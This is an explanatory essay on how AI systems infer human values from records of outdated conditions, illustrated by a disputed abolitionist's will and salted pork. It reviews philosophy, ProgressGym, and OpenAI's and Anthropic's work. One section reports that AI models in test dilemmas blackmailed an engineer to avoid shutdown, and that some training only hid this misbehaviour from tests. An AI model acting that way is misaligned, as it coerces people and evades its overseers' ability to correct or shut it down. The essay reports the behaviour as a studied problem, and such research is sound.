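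These distinctions help describe the trustees' disagreement in the Jackson case. Since Jackson had already appealed to equality in his will, the vote for freed people looks like a new application of a value he held. That favours the four trustees, but it doesn't establish that he would have put the vote ahead of schooling. If abolitionists had adopted a new value after his death, someone would still have had to decide whether his money should serve it. Van de Poel separates that kind of question from the description of a change, because a change in values can be progress, a step backwards or neither, and people may lack the experience to judge which.

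### Inferring one wish from another

De Font-Reaulx extends the account of means and ends, in which a vaccination is valuable for what it prevents, to options that nobody has faced. A person's behaviour reveals their values for only some outcomes, so a learner can be right about those and wrong about the rest. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. Statistics can sometimes solve it, as when a music service predicts that a listener will enjoy a band they have never heard, but not when the outcomes have no precedent.

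People make such predictions all the time. Someone who has never found a scorpion in their bedroom has never shown that they would object to one, but anyone can guess they would, because a scorpion threatens their health. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should also infer unknown wishes from known ones. As before, an option's impact is the difference it makes to the expected value of something else the person cares about.

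Suppose Jackson wanted freed people to be able to live independently, and valued this at 100 and its absence at 0 (all the figures here are invented). If spending his money on schools raises the chance of this from 30% to 40%, the impact is $40 - 30 = 10$. If spending it on a suffrage campaign raises the chance to 45%, the impact is 15, and the four trustees were right. But if Jackson wanted only that nobody should legally be a slave, the amendment had already achieved this with or without his money. Every option then has an impact of zero, and the heirs have the better case.

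This improves on arguing about the word "near", because it shows which facts and wishes the answer depends on. A historian could look for evidence on what schools achieved. But to use the method, the historian also needs to know what Jackson valued for its own sake, and his behaviour before abolition doesn't show whether that was legal freedom, independence or equality. The same problem arises with anything people could never influence, such as the weather.

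It also leaves open whose beliefs to use. Jackson thought lectures and newspapers would end slavery, but a war ended it. De Font-Reaulx raises this as an unsolved question and gives the example of someone who smokes only because they wrongly believe it is harmless. An assistant could give them what they want or what they would want if they knew the truth.

### When an idea comes apart

The schools and the vote became competing goals because abolition separated things that had previously gone together. Some AI safety researchers call this model splintering. A learner describes the world with a list of features, and an instruction that was clear while certain features occurred together becomes ambiguous when they don't. For example, many people once saw honour as a single thing, though it combined reputation, chastity and personal integrity. If a machine were told to increase honour, the instruction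 would be ambiguous when applied to an honest person with a bad reputation.

To see how this works for Jackson, take a simplified version of 1861 in which free people belong to nobody, can go to school and can vote, while slaves have none of these advantages. (In reality, many free Black Americans couldn't vote either.) Each feature is 1 if a person has it and 0 if not, and a learner scores freedom as

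$$R = \alpha \cdot \text{unowned} + \beta \cdot \text{schooled} + \gamma \cdot \text{voting}, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1.$$

A slave scores 0 and a free person scores 1 whatever the weights are, so no one can infer the weights from the records of 1861. Someone freed by the amendment but without a school or a vote scores $\alpha$. The work is finished if $\alpha = 1$, but if $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}$, two-thirds of it remains, and the choice between the schools and the campaign depends on $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

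A learner can detect the problem by checking whether reward functions that fit every old case differ on the new one, much like how Goel and colleagues' learner decides when to stop. It can then ask somebody, more or less as Jackson's executor did when he went to court for instructions. Asking works well when the person who gave the instruction can answer, but Jackson was dead and his friends gave different answers.

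The check also depends on the learner's list of features. A learner that didn't represent voting at all could not distinguish the last two terms, so it would not ask about them. With a very long list, the learner would ask too often, because almost every new situation separates some features that used to occur together. A program that stopped each time would never cook dinner, since every pig differs from the others in some way. It needs some idea of which differences people care about, which is part of what it was trying to learn.

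### What would they want if they knew everything?

The four trustees made a different kind of argument by appealing to what Jackson would want if he were alive. Philosophers have developed this approach into theories of what is good for a person. Peter Railton proposed in *Facts and Values* (1986) that a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want their actual self to want. In another paper, he describes a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising he is dehydrated. A better-informed version of the traveller would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

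Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea from one person to everyone in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown further together, and would act where those wishes agreed.

Railton's theory fits the traveller because the extra information is about how to feel better, which he already wants. Jackson's case is harder. A fully informed Jackson would know that Southern states later took the vote away from most of their Black citizens. He might conclude that a campaign in 1868 was a waste of money, or that it had needed far more. Under the theory, this fully informed Jackson's opinion is the one that counts, but nobody can ask him, and each trustee could imagine a Jackson who agreed with them.

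David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the fully informed adviser may not be possible. To compare two ways of life, a person may need to know what living each one is like. But some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives, such as that of an Amish woman who doesn't know what else society could offer her. Someone who has lived in the city first can't experience her life as she does. If they forget the city to do so, they can't compare the two lives until they remember both, and by then neither may feel as it did.

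Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that someone who had absorbed all this knowledge might have a very different character. The actual person could then reasonably ask why that other person's preferences should determine what is good for them. A version of the wife in 1890 who had lived both with and without the pill might value reproductive autonomy highly, but perhaps partly because living with the pill had changed her. A version with more facts and the same religious convictions might refuse the pill.

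Van de Poel argues that in all theories of this kind, deciding which conditions count as ideal is itself a value judgement. A programmer who extrapolated the wife's wishes by correcting only her beliefs about medicine might find that she wanted a safer way to space her children. Another who also removed the influence of her upbringing might find that she wanted a career.

Combining many people's wishes raises another problem. Van de Poel discusses a result from the philosopher Graham Oddie about people who adjust their desires because they care about one another. Under fairly mild conditions, they all come to desire the same things. But if one of them cares only about himself, the others may adopt his desires completely. Yudkowsky's procedure is different, and would also let people's knowledge and character develop, but agreement alone wouldn't show that its result was good.

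Yudkowsky's proposal, if applied in 1867, would have counted the wishes of the heirs and former slaveholders as well as those of the abolitionists. These groups might have agreed on too little for any money to be spent. The proposal would also have counted the wishes of the freed people. They weren't parties to the case about Jackson's will, which were his executor, his trustees, his heirs and the attorney general, but unlike Jackson, they could have said whether they would rather have schools or votes.

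## What do language models learn from records of older conditions?

An account book records only what a household did, but Francis Jackson also explained in his will what he wanted his money to achieve, and his trustees wrote letters about it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text of this kind to predict the next word from the words before it. Text often includes reasons, prices and complaints, which help to separate people's wishes from their circumstances. It also includes much advice that suited conditions nobody lives in any more.

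### What text adds to behaviour

A cookbook that tells readers to salt pork "so that it keeps until spring" gives a reason for the practice, which a record of how many pigs were salted could not. A language model trained on both the cookbook and text about refrigerators has the information it needs to infer that the reason no longer applies.

Writers leave out what their readers already know, so a cookbook from 1850 may give no reason for salting food. Most people in earlier centuries left no writing, and those who did may have given reasons that sounded respectable instead of their real ones. Stated reasons can also be sincere but wrong. A model that learned from old medical books why doctors bled their patients would still recommend bleeding unless it had also learned that the reason was false.

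### How old conditions enter the training

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge amount of text, most of which people wrote for other purposes. It then learns from examples of good answers. Finally, people or other models judge its answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. When the judges are people, developers call this stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

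Pretraining resembles behavioural cloning, but what the model predicts depends on the context. Suppose its training text includes 1,000 passages about storing pork. Of these, 900 date from before refrigerators and all recommend salting, while 10 of the 100 later ones do. If a question gives no hint of the date, the best prediction is that the answer will recommend salting with probability

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.91.$$

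If the question mentions a refrigerator, only the later passages are relevant, and the probability falls to 0.10. The model has learned both practices, but people asking about pork today seldom mention their refrigerator, for the same reason that the old account books didn't mention the larder.

Examples of good answers can correct this, but they also reflect the circumstances in which they were written. Someone who writes a sample project plan may allow two weeks for a piece of software because a human programmer needs that long. A model that learns from the plan may then quote two weeks for a job it can finish in an hour. Raters' judgements can also go out of date. If raters preferred answers that told people to check every sum, because models often got sums wrong, training on their preferences would still favour the warning after models had become reliable.

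These cases are hypothetical. Researchers could measure how often a model makes such mistakes by asking it the same question with and without a mention of the changed circumstance, and checking whether the answer changes when it should.

### Models of nine centuries

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the most ambitious early attempt in this field to use historical text, concerned values rather than practical advice. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues worried that AI systems trained on present-day judgements would reinforce present-day moral errors. They wanted systems to learn from how moral views had changed, and collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, legal documents and other text from 1221 to 2022.

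Researchers took two sizes of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and further trained a copy of each on text from each of nine centuries, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past. To measure a model's values, they asked it thousands of questions about moral dilemmas and outlooks on the world, and condensed the answers into 19 numbers. They counted two models' values as similar if their lists of numbers, treated as vectors, pointed in nearly the same direction.

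The framework sets three tasks, in which each step represents a century.

| Task | What the program has to do | Best score | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Match the values of the current century's model | 7.03 | 8 |
| Predict | Match the values of models from later centuries | 31.68 | 45 |
| Coevolve | Influence simulated people without holding back the historical change in their values | 38.96 | 45 |

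Qiu and colleagues compared programs that simply retrained on each new century's preferences with programs that extrapolated them. In the simplest extrapolation, a preference that was $-1$ in the last century and is $+1$ in this one becomes

$$2 \times 1 - (-1) = 3$$

in the next, so the program gives it three times the usual weight. The best score for predicting went to a program that made no forecasts and only retrained. A more elaborate extrapolation narrowly did best at the third task. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

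The scores are hard to interpret because some of the models' values barely differed between centuries. The main results don't include a program that kept its values fixed, so it is unclear how much of a score of 7.03 out of 8 came from following the changes. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that their models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

One likely reason is that Llama 3 had already learned from modern text. When asked about God and the king, the larger thirteenth-century model described what people believe "in many monarchies", which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than someone living under Henry III. Another modern language model had also cleaned the historical text and translated older English into modern English. Starting from a model trained on no modern text would remove the first problem, but there may be too little thirteenth-century writing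 to train one well.

Even perfect models of past writers would not separate what the writers wanted from the circumstances they lived in. Qiu and colleagues removed questions that depended on knowledge of a particular period, but the answers to the remaining questions can still depend on the period. One question is whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. A villager who needed the neighbours' help to bring in the harvest had a practical reason to say yes, and might have answered differently with a tractor. A program that extrapolates from such answers would treat a change caused by tractors as a trend in values.

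The same doubt affects measurements taken directly from the text. Qiu and colleagues found that religious content peaked in the sixteenth century and fell sharply after the seventeenth. That fits the history of the Reformation and the Enlightenment, but if printing became cheaper, people could have published more novels and price lists without becoming less religious. Qiu and colleagues warn that the mix of sources also changed over time. Their automatic measure of religion was unreliable too, and it did worse than giving every text the same score for texts from the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries.

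The second and third tasks also count resemblance to later centuries as progress. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about which direction progress takes, but the scoring rewards whatever direction history took, so it can't identify a change for the worse. Qiu and colleagues also consider new concepts a basic difficulty for any method that extrapolates from data. For instance, a program could predict that a growing dislike of large families will continue to grow, without arriving at the idea of reproductive autonomy.

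### Do reasons help a model in new situations?

Later work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives more direct evidence about what carries over from training. In an earlier Anthropic study, some AI models placed in fictional dilemmas blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and tried several remedies.

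They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its examples of harmless behaviour were ordinary conversations. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for conversation, but the dilemmas gave the model tools such as email. If none of the examples involved tools, they fit "don't do harm" and "don't do harm in a conversation" equally well, an ambiguity that leads to causal confusion.

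Kutasov and colleagues think that where the training left a gap, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, probably including science fiction about dangerous machines. Most of the writers of those stories had never used an AI system. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

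The most obvious remedy was to train on cases like the test. The researchers generated thousands of dilemmas in which the model could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept the responses in which it didn't. In a second version, they prompted the model to reason about its values while it wrote the responses, then removed the prompt before training. In a third set of examples, a person faced the dilemma instead, and the model gave advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

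| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with that reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice achieved as much as training on the larger set of similar dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on the advice also did best on a separate automated audit. Training on cases like the test lowered the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so it made the problem harder to detect.

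Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of it was specifically about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Even adding descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary harmlessness exercises helped a little, probably because the examples no longer all lacked tools.

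Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than using examples alone, and that doing both seems to work best. The experiments support this but don't isolate the effect of reasons. Claude made the advice examples by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, so advice on ethical problems did little by itself. But rewriting can improve an answer's conclusions as well as its reasons, and either could explain the difference.

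It is also uncertain how far the improvement extends. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations, so a model that passes them all might still do harm in a situation they don't cover. They ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models, and say that the methods may work less well as models become more capable. They also cannot fully explain why some of the methods work, which makes it hard to predict what the same training would do in new settings.

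### When the right behaviour is to stop

In these experiments, the situation changed but the right behaviour didn't. A model that had learned not to deceive people in a conversation also shouldn't deceive them by email. With old practices, the right behaviour often changes along with the situation, so a model should stop recommending salted pork once the reason for salting has gone. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether a model would drop a behaviour when the reason for it no longer applied.

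To test whether reasons help in the way Kutasov and colleagues propose, researchers could train one model on instructions to salt pork and another on the same instructions with the explanation that unsalted meat spoils before spring. They could then ask both what to do in a kitchen with a refrigerator. If the explanation helps, the second model should be more likely to recommend leaving the pork unsalted. Researchers could also train a third model with a false reason, such as that salt drives out bad humours, to see whether it identifies the error or still recommends salting.

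What a model learns might depend on how its training presents the reason for a behaviour. After learning from documents about the constitution, models answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude believes than when they asked what "you" believe. A model can evidently learn what a text says about a character without fully applying it to itself. Similarly, a model might correctly explain why people used to salt pork but still include salting in its meal plans.

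### Instructions that have gone out of date

Unlike a learner working from an account book, a chatbot can usually ask people what they want. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, relies on this in the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised guidance rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

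OpenAI's Model Spec treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, but not the only one. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone wants.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against two opposite mistakes. One is following instructions only literally, which fails in cases their writers didn't foresee. The other is when a model "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces the person's judgement with its own. The model may point out something the person has overlooked and help them think it over, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made.

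Suppose a company told its chatbot years ago to have customers mail in a signed form, and has since put the form online. A model that follows the instruction literally will keep telling customers to mail the form, but quietly dropping the instruction may cause trouble if the law still requires a signature on paper. Under the new guidance, the model should mention the online form to someone who can say whether the old instruction still applies. Mowshowitz reports that the model should also check when there is a new opportunity the person might want. This would cover a family that asks how to preserve food with salt and hasn't mentioned its new refrigerator.

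This approach allows for errors in inferred wishes and leaves the decision with the person. It is less useful when nobody can answer. Jackson's trustees had his instructions and plenty of context, but still disagreed about how to apply them. Asking also won't reveal an adapted preference if the person has never thought of wanting anything else, although mentioning the new option gives them a chance to consider it.

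The Spec can go out of date too, and the passage that Mowshowitz quotes applies the same approach to OpenAI's own instructions, including those in the Spec itself. Mowshowitz likes the discussion of letter and spirit but criticises many of the new examples because, in each one, several considerations support the same answer. Such examples don't show a model what to do when the considerations conflict. An instruction that clearly has no purpose left is easy to handle, but the company's paper form might still serve a purpose that nobody wrote down.

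A published rule is not evidence of how models behave. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and that it is testing new ways to teach the values (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Keeping up with changing norms

The revised Spec also tells models to follow relevant social norms, which change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and concluded that value alignment should be understood as an ongoing process between people and machines, rather than something a developer finishes before release. This matters in practice for a personal assistant that remembers its user, because its memory gradually becomes a record of older conditions.

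Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this. In a simulated society, every person has an assistant. Each person's values $V$ are a list of numbers, and so are the assistant's estimate of them, $M$, and the values that would work best in current conditions, $E$. At every step the assistant updates its estimate:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t.$$

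A high $\lambda$ means that it learns quickly, and a low one that it relies on old information. The person's values also move. Leaving out the influence of neighbours and random exploration, they follow

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t).$$

The last term is what the person learns from experience. The middle term is the assistant's influence, which pulls the person towards its picture of their past self. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength" because they assume that people trust and follow an assistant more when it acts consistently on their values.

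If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, these two equations imply that the person's values end up trailing behind by a constant distance:

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $v = 0.01$ and $w = 0.1$, someone without an assistant trails by 0.1. An assistant with $\alpha = 0.2$ that learns slowly, at $\lambda = 0.05$, widens the gap to 0.5. If it learns ten times as fast, the gap is 0.14. An assistant that keeps recommending salted pork because the family used to buy it could slow the family's adjustment to its refrigerator in this way, even though its record of what the family liked is accurate.

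In Tomašev and colleagues' model, people use an assistant more when its estimate of their values matches the values they hold, whether or not those values suit current conditions. The person's values and the assistant's estimate can therefore fall behind conditions together, and the person, still satisfied, may not notice. The researchers call this a trust trap. They conclude that assistants with a fixed alignment strength risk locking people into outdated values, and that more adaptive assistants may be safer.

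There is some evidence for the influence the model assumes. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views. But the size of the lag depends on numbers that nobody has estimated for real assistants and their users over several years, so the model shows how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is.

The larger difficulty is the assumption that each set of conditions has values that suit it best. In the model, a person does well by holding values close to $E$, so someone who refuses to adapt on principle looks the same as someone who hasn't adapted yet. An opponent of slavery in South Carolina in 1850 would have scored badly. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no claim about what people ought to value and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. An assistant that adapted quickly to its user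 would leave the abolitionist's convictions alone, but one that adapted to prevailing norms would try to talk the abolitionist out of them.
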